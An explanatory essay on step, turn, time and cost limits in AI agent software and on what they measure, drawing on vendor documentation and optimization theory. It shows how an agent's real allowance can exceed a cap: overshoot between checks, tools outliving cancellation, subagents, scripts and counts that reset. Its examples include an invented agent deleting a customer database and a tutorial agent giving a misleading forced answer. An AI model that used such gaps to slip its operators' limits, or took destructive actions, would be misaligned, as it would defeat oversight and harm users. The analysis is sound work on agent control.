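# Step limits, action counts and time caps on AI agents: what they measure and what they restrain

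## How an agent runs, and what a limit on its actions could measure

An AI agent is a language model that software calls repeatedly until a task ends. The model can use tools to run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages. Most agent software also lets a developer limit the number of rounds, the running time or the money spent. Such a limit might make an agent safer in two different ways. A limit of twenty actions, for example, might restrict how hard the agent can push toward its goal, or how much damage it can do on the way. Whether it does either depends on what a count of actions measures.

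### The loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to run a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool or a limit ends the run.

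In the worked example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model first requests a run of the test suite, and three tests fail. It then opens the two relevant files. In its third reply, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. Its last reply is plain text reporting the fix. The job takes four turns, where a turn is one model reply together with any tool calls it requests. It takes five tool calls, since the second and third replies each request two.

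Companies use different terms for the parts of an agent's work. *Loop Control*, a guide to the web company Vercel's software kit for building agents, uses "steps" for what Anthropic's guide calls "turns". Bolin uses "turn" for everything from a user's message to the agent's final answer, and notes that this could include hundreds of tool calls. One "turn" in one company's figures may therefore equal several hundred in another's. From here on, "turn" means one reply and its tool calls, and "uninterrupted run" means everything from a human's message to the moment the agent stops.

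"Action" is an even looser term. It covers anything the agent does to its environment, and what counts as one action depends on the harness. A shell command is a single tool call whether it deletes one file or starts a script that deletes ten thousand.

Three kinds of limit matter most. A step limit caps the number of turns or tool calls, after which the harness ends the run. A wall-clock cap limits the elapsed time of one command or the whole run. A cost cap limits the dollars spent or the tokens used (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write). These limits catch different problems. A command that hangs can last for hours but use only one turn, and a model can use many tokens reasoning before it takes any action. A wall-clock cap can also run out while the user is away, so Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, counts only the time its agents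 spend working.

The harness applies all of these from outside the model, so they bind whether or not the prompt mentions them.

### Two invented runs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why an invoicing program gets some totals wrong by a cent. The agent opens 300 files, one after another, and then changes one line, which corrects the totals.

Suppose another developer asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent issues one command, which deletes the only copy of the customer database.

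Both runs are made up and deliberately extreme. The bug hunt took 301 tool calls and the deletion took one. A step limit of 50 would have stopped the bug hunt before it fixed anything but allowed the deletion.

The figure of 301 also depends on how the model examines the files, even when the bug and the fix are the same. If the model had asked for ten files in each reply, it would have read them all in 30 turns and made the edit in one more. If it had run a single search command across all 300 files, it might have needed only two tool calls in total.

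### Effort and power

People who worry about advanced AI often talk about optimization pressure, meaning how strongly an agent's choices push outcomes toward its goal. The term conflates two quantities, and the examples of the bug hunt and the deletion show how they differ.

Effort is the attempts, checks and computation that go into an agent's search, while power concerns only the result. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed judging an optimizer by how unlikely an outcome at least as good would have been without it. The method is to rank all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and calculate what share are at least as good as the one it got. A smaller share means greater power. Yudkowsky expressed this power in bits, so a one-in-a-thousand result is about ten bits.

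The bug hunt scores high on both. It took a lot of reading, and a random change to a random line would almost never have corrected the totals. But the second score depends on what we assume would have happened without the agent. The fix is very unlikely compared with random edits, but it may count for almost nothing compared with what the program's original author would have done that morning. To calculate any figure for power, someone has to choose a reference distribution, which is the spread of outcomes expected with no optimizer at work.

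The deletion took very little effort on any view, but its power depends on whose goal is used to measure it. If the goal is only to free disk space, its power is high, because few commands picked at random would clear so much. If the goal is what the developer wanted, a working server with more free space, the result ranks below doing nothing and the power is about zero, even though the action count is the same.

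The definition of power doesn't include how many tries a result took, and one reader objected to this in the discussion under *Measuring Optimization Power*. Yudkowsky, answering a related comment there, treated effort as a separate question because one kind of search can get bogged down where another succeeds at once. Another commenter admitted to having confused power with effort for years, and added that "pressure" sometimes just means effort.

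The number of turns, which a step limit caps, is at best a direct but incomplete measure of effort. A model can reason at length inside a single reply, and Anthropic's harness has a separate setting for how much it does so. Treating the number of turns as a measure of power also requires showing that more rounds of trying lead to outcomes that would otherwise have been unlikely.

### Footprint

An agent's footprint is how much it changes the world. It includes both wanted and unwanted changes, each weighted by its size and by how hard it is to undo.

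OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, lists side effects, which are roughly the part of the footprint that nobody asked for. The list includes purchases, emails, deleted files, wider access permissions, work handed to a second agent, and even fetching a web page, if the address contains someone's private data. It also includes generating text, because that uses the customer's time and money. OpenAI tells its models to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones.

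By this standard, the bug hunt has a very small footprint, because reading 300 files doesn't change them and a programmer can restore the one edited line in seconds. The deletion has a very large one. Unlike power, footprint can be compared without knowing what either agent was trying to achieve.

An agent's footprint can also shrink as it takes more actions. OpenAI wants the model to consider backing up the data or doing a dry run before an irreversible step, and each of those adds an action. An agent that had copied the database, checked the copy and then deleted the original would have used three or four tool calls instead of one, but somebody could have restored the data.

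### Three ways to read the count

What, then, might the number of actions be good for? There are three answers worth testing, and each has a decent case.

On the pressure reading, the action count tracks how hard the agent is optimizing, because each action is another attempt and each result is information the agent can use in the next one. In Bolin's account of the loop, the agent takes in a tool's output and tries again. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* stresses that an agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at each step to judge its progress. An agent with no turns left has to keep its current guess. If difficult goals take many rounds of correction, a cap on rounds limits which goals the agent can reach, and so limits its power as well as its effort.

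The footprint reading starts from the fact that a model can affect the world only through its tools. Without tool calls, it leaves only some text and a small bill. Each call adds some chance of breaking, sending or spending something, and Anthropic warns in its guide that errors can compound as an agent works on its own. Most calls may be harmless, but an agent that makes a thousand of them has had more occasions to do harm than one that makes ten, regardless of its goal or how cleverly it pursued it.

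The third answer is that the count tracks neither, and a limit serves only to stop faulty runs and control spending. Much of what developers write about limits fits this view. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, explains in *Setting Limits* that a model can get "stuck" on a task it has no realistic prospect of finishing, and that commands sometimes hang. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends caps on iterations because they make response times more even, which helps with planning capacity and forecasting cost. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* presents turn caps as a way to manage usage. OpenAI's rules call for explicit bounds on what an agent may do unsupervised, but the sample record of such bounds has fields for permitted tools, a latest time and a maximum cost, and none for a number of actions. *Building effective agents* is a partial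 exception because it describes a maximum number of iterations as a way "to maintain control", which could mean control of the agent or of spending.

The pressure and footprint readings can both be true. The deflationary reading is that both are false, though a few weak correlations would not refute it.

The two invented runs show that a count cannot rank every pair of runs by pressure or by damage, but hardly anyone would claim that it can. A defender of the pressure reading can instead compare how far the same agent gets on the same bug with 50 turns and with 400. A defender of the footprint reading can likewise keep the kind of work fixed and vary only the amount. Both readings then become claims about averages, with much else held constant, so two anecdotes can't refute them or settle the matter in favor of the deflationary reading.

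A cap on the number of actions could prevent some accidents even if that number is a useless gauge of danger. When the harness ends a run, it stops whatever the agent would have done next, good or bad, but not processes the agent has already started. How many accidents the cap prevents depends on whether they tend to happen late in a run or, like the deletion, on the first command.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

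Software documentation is the first source to consult because it specifies what a limit counts and what happens when an agent reaches it. It also records what developers intended. It can't establish how a limit affects an agent's behavior, and a developer who sets a cap to save money may still restrain the agent.

Theory can relate the number of tries to the quality of the best result, or the number of actions to the size of the side effects, given assumptions about how the tries are related and what each action can do. Even a sound derivation may be of little use for agents that don't fit its assumptions. For example, tries are not independent random draws if the agent learns from each failure, or if it repeats the same failed command forty times.

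Controlled experiments come closest to a direct test, because a researcher can fix the model and the task, vary only the limit, and see what changes. But a typical test records whether the agent completed the task. That result bears on the pressure reading and provides little evidence about the footprint reading, unless someone also checked what else the agent had altered in the test environment. These environments are also usually sealed off, so deleting a database in one of them doesn't affect any real user.

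Records from deployed agents cover work with real stakes, but under much less controlled conditions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that when customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, the company can examine individual tool calls but can't join them into whole runs. Anthropic can follow whole runs of its own coding agent, Claude Code, but that is a single product used overwhelmingly for programming. The paper calls the length of an uninterrupted run an "imperfect proxy" for autonomy. Faster models shorten runs and more ambitious users lengthen them, and the logs record only the net result. A random sample of tool calls also over-represents agents that make many of them, so the bug hunt, with its 301 calls, would be far more likely to appear in it than the deletion, which took one.

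Accident reports have the opposite bias, because nobody files one for the thousands of runs in which an agent reads some files and changes a line without incident. A single well-documented accident can prove that one command is enough to do great harm, but working out whether long runs are more dangerous than short ones also requires a count of the uneventful runs.

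## What the limits in agent software count and when they stop a run

A turn limit of two would have stopped the four-turn bug fix in Anthropic's guide after the agent had read the files but before it had edited anything. The developer's program would have received an error instead of an answer, along with the cost so far, the number of turns and a session ID. The developer could use that ID to resume the run under a higher limit, with the test results and both files still in the agent's prompt.

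A limit of three should have been enough, because this setting counts only turns in which the model uses a tool, and the last reply was plain text. OpenAI's equivalent software, the Agents SDK, would count that reply too, because OpenAI defines a turn as one call to the model plus any tool calls that come with it. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the software raises an error once a run exceeds its turn limit. With a limit of three, that error would come just after the tests had passed, so the developer's program would record a failure even though the bug was fixed.

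Other software would count the same job differently. It took five tool calls, so a limit on tool calls would have to be at least five. LangGraph, a popular library for building agents, would count about eight.

### Units, defaults and stopping points

LangGraph, a library from the company LangChain, runs an agent as a graph of functions. One function calls the model, another runs the tools, and the developer can add more. LangChain calls each round of execution a "super-step". Functions that run side by side share a super-step, and functions that run in sequence take one each. A model call therefore uses one, and the tools called in response share one more, however many there are. On LangChain's forum, a developer answering nirgi's *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* worked out a formula from the source code that adds one for starting the graph. The bug fix had four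 model calls and three rounds of tools, so LangGraph's figure is eight, including the start. LangChain's *recursion_limit* gives 25 as the default maximum.

LangChain also offers separate limits on model calls and tool calls, and the tool-call limit can cover every tool or just one, such as web search. Strands Agents, an open-source kit from AWS, lets developers cap turns, output tokens or total tokens. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from other programs to the companies that run the models. Its *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes caps on model calls or dollars spent per session. LiteLLM can't count shell commands that an agent runs on its own machine, because they never pass through the gateway.

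| Software | Unit | Default | When it checks | At the limit | When the count restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Agent SDK | Turns that use tools; dollars | None | Between turns | Error without a final answer; the developer can resume | Turn count: for a message still waiting when the limit hits |
| OpenAI, Agents SDK | Model calls | 10 (version 0.6.0) | Between turns | Error, or a reply the developer wrote in advance | With each run |
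| LangChain, model-call limit | Model calls | None | Before each model call | Quiet end, or error | With each run, or never within a conversation |
| LangChain, tool-call limit | Tool calls, for all tools or one | None | Before the tools run | Refusal of the extra calls, quiet end, or error | With each run, or never within a conversation |
| LangChain, LangGraph | Super-steps | 25 | After each super-step | Error | With each run |
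| Strands Agents | Turns; output tokens; total tokens | None | Before each turn | Stop with a stated reason; history stays usable | With each call |
| LiteLLM | Model calls; dollars | None | Before each model call | Refusal of the request | After an hour, unless the developer changes it |

Most of these limits are off until a developer turns them on. The two exceptions, OpenAI's kit and LangGraph, have low defaults. Tessl, which publishes reference pages for software libraries, lists OpenAI's default as ten turns as of version 0.6.0. LangGraph's default of 25 allows about twelve model calls, and it may no longer apply to agents made with LangChain's standard function, create_agent. That function stopped at 25 in October 2025, when UK59 hit the error and asked *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?* The release notes for LangChain 1.2.14, from March 2026, list a change to the function's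 limit.

Developers who hit a default limit seem to treat it as an obstacle. UK59 was advised to raise the limit to 50. LangChain's own troubleshooting page recommends checking for an infinite loop if the error is unexpected and otherwise raising the limit, which its example sets to 1,000. One of the company's packages also has a minimum, *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, and rejects any setting below 25 because a lower one "would break otherwise-valid runs". Forum posts overrepresent developers annoyed by a limit, since those whose looping agent stopped at 25 have no reason to post. Still, LangChain's own example raises the default forty-fold in one line, so the default is hardly there to hold back a capable agent.

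### Why a run can exceed its cap

The programmer who blogs as LinuxJedi could find no documentation of what Claude Code does when spending reaches its budget, so LinuxJedi set the budget to one cent and asked for a 2,000-word essay about bees. Claude Code stopped with an error saying it had reached its maximum budget of $0.01, and reported a total cost of about 8.4 cents.

The run had spent eight times its budget before the essay on bees was under way. Almost all of that money went on input, which came to nearly 32,000 tokens, while the model had produced 48 tokens of output. The input was presumably so large because Claude Code sends its standing instructions and tool descriptions with even the shortest request.

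LinuxJedi theorizes that Claude Code adds the cost of each reply to a total after the reply arrives, and only then compares the total with the cap. Other makers describe the same design. Strands checks its limits at the start of each loop and never during a model call, so Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent* calls its token limits a "soft cap". LiteLLM adds the price of each successful call to a running total and checks that total before the next call. Its sample error message shows $5.0032 spent on a budget of $5.00.

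When software checks a spending cap only between turns, a run can exceed the cap by up to the cost of one turn. An overshoot that is trivial against a five-dollar cap is enormous against a one-cent cap. It therefore helps to set the cap at many times the cost of a typical turn, though a single very expensive turn can still cause a large overshoot.

Even the cost of one turn varies. LinuxJedi found that running the same command a second time was much cheaper, probably because the provider had stored the long prompt and charged less to reuse it. The same dollar cap may therefore allow more work in one run than in another, even with the same agent and task.

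Each call to the model resends the conversation so far, and Strands counts that input towards the token cap every time. If the conversation grows by 1,000 tokens per call, and we ignore the output, the first call uses 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the third 3,000, so a cap of 10,000 allows four calls. Eight calls would need 36,000. Doubling the number of calls takes more than three times the tokens, approaching four times on longer runs, so doubling a token cap gives the agent much less than twice the working time.

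Overshoot affects safety as well as cost. In Strands, the tools the model requested in one turn always run to completion before the harness checks the limits again. So the command that deleted the customer database in the earlier example would have finished even if its turn had put the run over every limit.

A time cap can expire while a tool is running, but stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop the tool. Strands lets a developer cancel an agent from a timer. In the Python version, most tools finish before the agent responds to the cancellation. In the TypeScript version, tools can be written to stop when they receive the cancellation signal, but the others still run to the end. An agent with a thirty-second timer can therefore run for an hour if it calls a tool that takes that long.

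The remedy is to put a time limit on the tool itself. OpenAI's kit can raise an error when a tool runs past that limit. LangGraph added timeouts for individual functions in May 2026, and jeong's *LangGraph 1.2 Deep Dive* connects the change to model calls that hang and outside tools that stall forever.

### What becomes of the unfinished work

Stopping a run doesn't undo the changes the agent has already made. If the harness stops an agent after it has edited forty files, those edits remain, but the developer usually doesn't get the agent's account of what it did.

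How much the developer loses depends on the software. Anthropic's kit returns the final text only when a run succeeds. OpenAI's lets the developer write a reply in advance, and its sample is an apology for not finishing within the turn limit, with a request that the user narrow the question. The user would see the same message whether the agent had done nothing or nearly everything. Without such a reply, the developer gets only an error. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that they could not retrieve the last tool result, even though some of the work seemed to be complete. LangGraph's error causes the same problem, and the reply to nirgi recommended saving the agent's state after every super-step so that a program could recover it or resume from it.

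The harness can also make the model answer with whatever it has. LangChain's *Max Iterations*, an early tutorial for the library, shows how that can go wrong. Its prompt tells an agent that its only tool is Jester, that Jester must be called three times before it works, and that anyone who denies Jester exists is lying. No such tool exists. Under a limit of two steps, the agent tries Jester twice, gets an error message each time, and returns a fixed sentence saying that it stopped because of the limit. The tutorial then switches on an option that gives the model one last reply, without tools. This time the agent answers, "Jester is the tool to use for this question." A user who saw only that answer would not know that a limit had ended the run.

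By default, LangChain's current limit on tool calls lets the run continue. It blocks calls over the limit, gives the model the reason, and lets the agent use its other tools until the model ends the run. For example, an agent that has used up its web searches can still run shell commands. The separate limit on model calls has to end the run because the agent can't continue without another reply from the model. LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* ends it without an error unless the developer asks for one.

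How much a limit restrains an agent also depends on whether the count carries over to the next run. Strands resets a reused agent's counters each time a program calls it. In Anthropic's kit, if a user's message is still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit, that message gets a new count. LiteLLM's counters expire after an hour by default, and they depend on a session label that the calling program supplies, so a new label presumably starts a new count. If the count restarts with each run, an agent with a limit of 30 turns can take 300 when a person or script tells it to continue nine times. LangChain's limits can instead cover a whole conversation, provided the developer has set up storage to keep the count between runs. Of the limits in the table, this comes closest to capping everything an agent does for one user.

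### What the makers say the limits are for

The Jester tutorial recommends a cap so that agents don't "go haywire and take too many steps", but it doesn't explain what counts as too many. Its prompt is designed to trick the agent into continuing forever. In LangChain's *Cap the max number of iterations*, the JavaScript version of the same lesson, the agent without a cap nevertheless stopped by itself after about seven seconds and answered "Jester".

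LangChain's later pages are more specific, describing the limit on model calls as a way to prevent infinite loops and excessive costs and to test agents within a fixed budget. The limit on tool calls is meant to restrict calls to expensive outside services, limit web searches and database queries, and prevent runaway loops. LangChain also lists "safety" among the uses of the model-call limit, and the danger it names there is an agent that loops or keeps calling itself. LiteLLM offers its caps to control runaway costs.

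Anthropic's guide similarly notes that a vague request such as "improve this codebase" can keep an agent going for a long time, and it recommends a budget for agents in production. One of its code samples sets a limit of 30 turns to "prevent runaway sessions". In October 2025, Anthropic's reference for the Claude Code command line listed a turn limit but no spending limit. A later *CLI reference* lists both. Both work only when Claude Code runs without a person at the keyboard, which fits the idea that a cap substitutes for someone watching the screen.

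The same companies also offer safeguards against harmful actions, which check what the agent is about to do. LangChain suggests that a person approve database writes and financial transactions before they happen. It is also testing a feature that blocks a tool call if a second model estimates the probability that the call is risky or unauthorized by the user at 0.5 or above. Anthropic lets developers forbid particular tools, require approval for others, or run their own check on a command before the harness carries it out. Any of these could have caught the database deletion on the first turn.

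This division of labor supports the deflationary reading, at least as an account of what the makers intend. But a loop that sends the same email forty times is harmful as well as faulty, and a spending cap could stop it too.

LangChain also lets developers limit calls to one named tool. The company suggests this for expensive services and rate limits, but a developer could also use it to allow an agent only one outgoing email or three purchases. Such a cap restrains footprint much more directly than a cap on all tool calls, which counts every call equally, whatever its effect. One email has a fairly definite effect, as long as the tool can't send it to thousands of people.

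### One task, four counts

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to rename a function that appears in 200 files. The agent could edit the files one at a time or request 20 edits in each of 10 replies. It could also write a short shell script that makes all the changes at once, or hand the whole job to a subagent, a second agent that it starts and instructs. The table's counts exclude the search for the files and include a closing message. The last row covers only the main agent, and the last column assumes a plain agent in LangGraph.

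| Method | Turns that use tools | Tool calls | Model calls | Super-steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit per turn | 200 | 200 | 201 | 402 |
| Twenty edits per turn | 10 | 200 | 11 | 22 |
| One shell script | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| One request to a subagent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If all goes well, the programmer gets the same 200 changed files each time, but the number of tool-using turns varies by a factor of 200.

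An agent that renames a function in 200 files, editing one file per turn, would reach LangGraph's default limit of 25 super-steps after about a dozen files. The function would then be renamed in 12 places and unchanged in 188, and the program would probably no longer run. The programmer would have been better off with no edits or with all of them. An agent that edits 20 files per turn would finish every edit within the default ten turns in OpenAI's kit, but would hit the limit on its closing message. A script that edits all the files at once would stay within every limit in either kit, even if it contained a mistake that damaged all 200 files.

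TanStack, which makes a JavaScript kit for AI applications, warns that the kit's *maxIterations* limit counts model turns and that one turn can contain many tool calls. It advises developers who want to limit tool calls to write a separate check. That check would count 200 calls for each of the first two methods but only one for the script, because the harness passes the command to the shell and doesn't count what happens inside.

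"Parallel" here means that one reply from the model contains several tool calls, which the harness may not run at the same time. In Anthropic's kit, read-only tools can run simultaneously, but edits and shell commands run one after another to avoid conflicts. Putting twenty edits in one reply takes nineteen fewer calls to the model than sending them one per reply, but the harness still makes the edits in sequence.

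nirgi's question shows that real agents do bundle their calls. The agent had a limit of 50 and finished without reaching it, yet the logs showed 17 model calls and 60 tool calls. That works out at nearly four tool calls for each round of tools. The reply put the run at 33 to 35 super-steps and then gave the fuller formula, which also covers extra functions that a developer inserts around the model, for instance to check each prompt. Some of these take a super-step of their own every time. A plain agent with a limit of 50 gets 25 model calls, the formula implies, but with one such function before each model call and another at the start of the run it gets 16.

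The formula may be slightly off. If nirgi's agent had exactly those two functions, as the reply assumed, its 17 model calls should have failed, but they didn't. Whatever the exact figure, adding code around an agent can cut its allowance by a third, even when the model, task and tools stay the same. The reply advised setting the super-step limit far above what a normal run needs, as a guard against endless loops, and capping model calls and tool calls separately.

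The main agent's count excludes work done by subagents. In Anthropic's kit, a subagent starts with a fresh conversation and returns only its final response, as the result of a single tool call, whether it made 200 edits or none. Anthropic warns that the basic usage figures for a run cover only the main agent, and it provides a separate set for the main agent and its subagents together. The dollar budget, however, includes subagents' spending.

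### Faster models and parallel subagents under a time limit

A time limit treats the script and the 200 separate edits more sensibly, since it measures how long they take. But the amount of work an agent can do in a minute varies. Under a ten-minute cap, a model that takes 20 seconds per turn gets 30 turns, while one that takes 5 seconds gets 120. Upgrading from the slower model to the faster one therefore quadruples the number of turns allowed, even if nobody changes the cap.

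Bernstein, a program that gives tasks to coding agents, sets a default turn limit based on the difficulty of the task, the speed of the model and the time available, as *Explicit max_turns on task create* explains. A fast model gets more turns than a slow one in the same amount of time. This suits a limit meant to catch runs that have gone wrong, because a fast model takes more turns even when a run is going well, but it is less suited to holding an agent to a fixed number of attempts. Bernstein therefore also lets developers set an exact limit, which its documentation suggests for benchmarks, where every model should get the same number of turns.

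Subagents loosen a time limit further because they can work simultaneously. If the main agent starts ten subagents and each takes 120 turns, together they take 1,200 turns in the same ten minutes. The main agent's turn limit might count only the turn in which that agent requested all ten.

A dollar budget is the better limit here, since ten subagents cost roughly ten times as much as one. In Anthropic's kit, once the total reaches the cap, the main agent can't start another subagent, and Claude Code stops any still running in the background. This requires version 2.1.217 or later. Like a cap in minutes, a cap in dollars loosens over time, but it does so because a dollar buys more turns when prices fall.

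## What theory says about the number of actions and optimization

An agent can rename a function in 200 files with one tool call or with 200. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power scores both runs the same because it depends only on the result. A count of actions can still be evidence of optimization power if there is a limit on what a given number of actions can achieve, or on how much an agent can learn while taking them. Theorists have worked out limits of both kinds.

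### Scoring a result in bits

Power is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of doing at least as well without the optimizer:

power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one reached)

The probability P comes from the reference distribution. If that distribution assigns equal probability to all outcomes, P is the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Each extra bit means that P is half as large.

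Suppose a server has eight possible configurations, and an agent that wants speed finds the second fastest. Two of the eight are at least that fast, so P is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of definitions like this one, uses the same numbers. The fastest configuration would score 3 bits, the maximum here, and the slowest would score zero. An agent that tested all eight configurations gets the same score as one that picked the same configuration immediately.

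The formula doesn't count trials, since effort is a separate quantity. A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* gives an example in which great effort produces a low score. An AI's only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, to power an endless check that the coin is gone. Its score is about one bit, since the coin already had an even chance of not landing heads.

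Bits also add up across separate tasks. Another commenter imagined a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight states, only one of which is best. It scores 3 bits on one puzzle and 6 bits on two, though it is no better at solving them. The commenter proposed calling the total "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "power" for the machine's expected score on a single puzzle. By that usage, an agent that closes a thousand easy support tickets exerts a lot of optimization pressure and takes a lot of actions. Both totals rise with the number of tickets, even though the agent optimizes no harder on each one.

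### A ceiling that rises with every step

The best theoretical case for counting actions is that an agent can do only so many different things in a short run. Suppose an agent has k options at each step. Over N steps, it can choose among kᴺ sequences of actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) counts an agent's options the same way. Suppose also that the world is deterministic, so the same sequence always leads to the same outcome.

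Now take a random sequence as the reference, with every sequence equally likely. Whatever outcome the agent reached, at least one sequence leads there, namely the one it took. A random sequence therefore does at least as well with a probability of 1/kᴺ or more. Taking the negative logarithm gives a ceiling:

power ≤ N log₂ k

Twenty steps with six options each allow at most 20 × 2.585, or about 52 bits of optimization. A result at that ceiling would come up once in about 3.7 quadrillion random runs. Ten steps allow half as many bits. On these assumptions, a step limit limits an agent's power, however clever the agent is and even if it adapts to what it observes.

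The ceiling holds only in a deterministic world, because luck can push a score above it. Suppose an agent's only choice is whether to buy a lottery ticket, and it buys one that wins at odds of one in ten million. The ceiling for one step with two options is 1 bit, but this result scores about 24 bits. Over many tickets, the average score would be close to zero.

The ceiling also counts sequences of actions, and many sequences usually lead to the same outcome. Research on empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future, counts the outcomes instead. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that in a deterministic world with distinct states, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states it can reach. For example, a walker on an endless street grid might move one block north, south, east or west at each step. Twenty steps allow 4²⁰ routes (40 bits), but the walker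 can end up at only 441 corners (8.8 bits). Doubling the walk to 40 steps adds 40 bits to the route count but only about two bits to the corner count.

An agent won't necessarily go to the states it can reach. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares a hiker who stays on a peak, with every trail still open, to one who picks a trail and walks down it. A step limit restricts which trails the hiker could finish, but we can infer little from it about which one the hiker will take. The paper also proves that in continuous environments an agent can have unlimited empowerment and still gain almost nothing when someone gives it a task. For example, a walker who could stop at any of a million points along one inch of pavement would have about 20 bits of control but couldn't get anywhere useful.

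### When one action is a thousand tokens

A limit of twenty steps gives a ceiling of 52 bits when each action is a press of one of six buttons. The ceiling is much higher for a language model, whose actions are pieces of text. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token allows up to log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so four tokens are enough to exceed 52 bits. A single action of 1,000 tokens allows about 16,600 bits, and an agent with six buttons would need more than 6,400 steps to have a ceiling that high.

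Most of those bits don't reflect interesting choices. Nearly all random strings of tokens are gibberish, so measuring against random typing credits the model with many bits just for writing code that runs. Even if only one bit in a hundred reflects a choice between working programs, a single action would still have 166 bits, about three times the ceiling for twenty button presses. The text can also be a script or an instruction to a subagent, which sets off many more operations while the harness counts one call.

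For these agents, the ceiling depends on how much the model writes and hardly at all on the number of turns. Twenty turns of 1,000 tokens each and one turn of 20,000 tokens both have a ceiling of about 332,000 bits. A token cap would therefore be closer to the quantity in the theorem than a step limit is. But any practical cap would leave the ceiling so high that it would rule out almost nothing a developer might worry about.

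### Two locks with the same combination

The case for step limits looks stronger when we consider how an agent finds a good sequence of actions. A lock with 20 switches, each up or down, has 1,048,576 possible settings. If only one setting opens the lock, opening it counts as 20 bits of optimization, whatever method the agent uses.

Suppose the lock has 20 switches and clicks whenever one is in the right position. The agent can check them one at a time and needs at most 20 tries. If the lock does nothing until all 20 switches are right, the agent has to try combinations of all 20, which takes about 524,000 tries on average. Partial feedback falls in between. If a light comes on whenever a group of five switches is right, the agent needs at most 32 tries per group, or 128 for all four groups.

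An agent capped at 50 tries would still open the clicking lock, but it would open the silent one only about once in 21,000 runs.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, after a reader described the task of writing ten million bits in which every bit matches its neighbors. Only two of the 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible strings qualify, but a few lines of code can produce one. Yudkowsky replied that the task is easy only for someone who sees the pattern. A mind that could only submit whole strings to a pass-or-fail test, and couldn't turn that test into a check on single bits, would find it extremely hard.

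A test suite that lists each failing test shows an agent its partial progress, while a login page that only rejects wrong passwords does not. A hundred turns may therefore be plenty for passing the tests but useless for guessing the password.

An agent that guesses at random and keeps its best guess gains power very slowly, even if it can tell which guess was best. Suppose it makes n independent draws from the reference distribution. The n draws divide the ranking of outcomes into n + 1 stretches that are equally long on average, so only about 1/(n + 1) of outcomes beat the best draw. Its score is therefore about log₂(n + 1) bits:

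| Random tries | Approximate power of the best one |
|---|---|
| 15 | 4 bits |
| 50 | 5.7 bits |
| 400 | 8.6 bits |
| 1,023 | 10 bits |
| 1,048,575 | 20 bits |

An agent that learns nothing from its failures needs twice as many tries for each extra bit of optimization, so raising its limit from 50 to 400 tries adds about three bits. But with the clicking lock, each try settles one switch, so 20 tries give 20 bits.

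This partly supports the pressure reading, which holds that the action count tracks how hard an agent is optimizing. More rounds can produce results that would otherwise have been very unlikely, but the gain comes mostly from what the agent learns in each round, which the count doesn't measure. How much real agents learn from extra turns has to be tested in experiments.

### How much an observation can add

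*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, published by Touchette and Lloyd in 2000, gives a precise limit on what learning can add in control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems. Touchette and Lloyd measure control by entropy, the uncertainty, in bits, about a system's state. Twenty switches in completely unknown positions have 20 bits of entropy. If a controller makes sure they are all up, the entropy falls to zero.

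Their inequality is:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

- ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy by a controller that observes the system before acting. Engineers call this closed-loop control.
- ΔH_open is the largest reduction available to a controller that acts without looking, which is open-loop control.
- I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state, X, and the controller's choice of action, C. It is the number of bits someone could learn about the initial state from seeing which action the controller chose.

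Each bit of information about the system can thus remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what a blind controller could remove.

The simplest case is a single switch that the controller can flip or leave alone. Flipping a switch in an unknown position leaves it in an unknown position, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that can see the switch flips it only when it is down, so the switch always finishes in the up position, and one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. With 20 independent switches, a controller that sees seven can remove at most 7 bits. If it misreads each switch 11 percent of the time, each look provides only about half a bit of information.

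Touchette and Lloyd's longer 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compares an open-loop controller to a hand brake, which does the same thing whatever the state of the car. The comparison helps explain the proof. Across all the starting states in which an observing controller would choose one particular action, it behaves just like an open-loop controller that always takes that action, so within that group it can't remove more than ΔH_open. Observing helps only by sorting the starting states into such groups, which reduces entropy by I(X;C) bits on average.

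The inequality implies that a cap on observations limits how much control an agent can gain from them. We can treat a whole run as one long action in a deterministic environment. If the agent makes N observations that carry at most b bits each, they can add at most N × b bits to its control.

In practice, the allowance is very large because b is large. A tool result of 1,000 tokens can carry up to about 16,600 bits, and one search command can return lines from 300 files. The agent also starts with information from its training and the prompt. A step limit doesn't restrict that information, which may include exactly what the agent needs.

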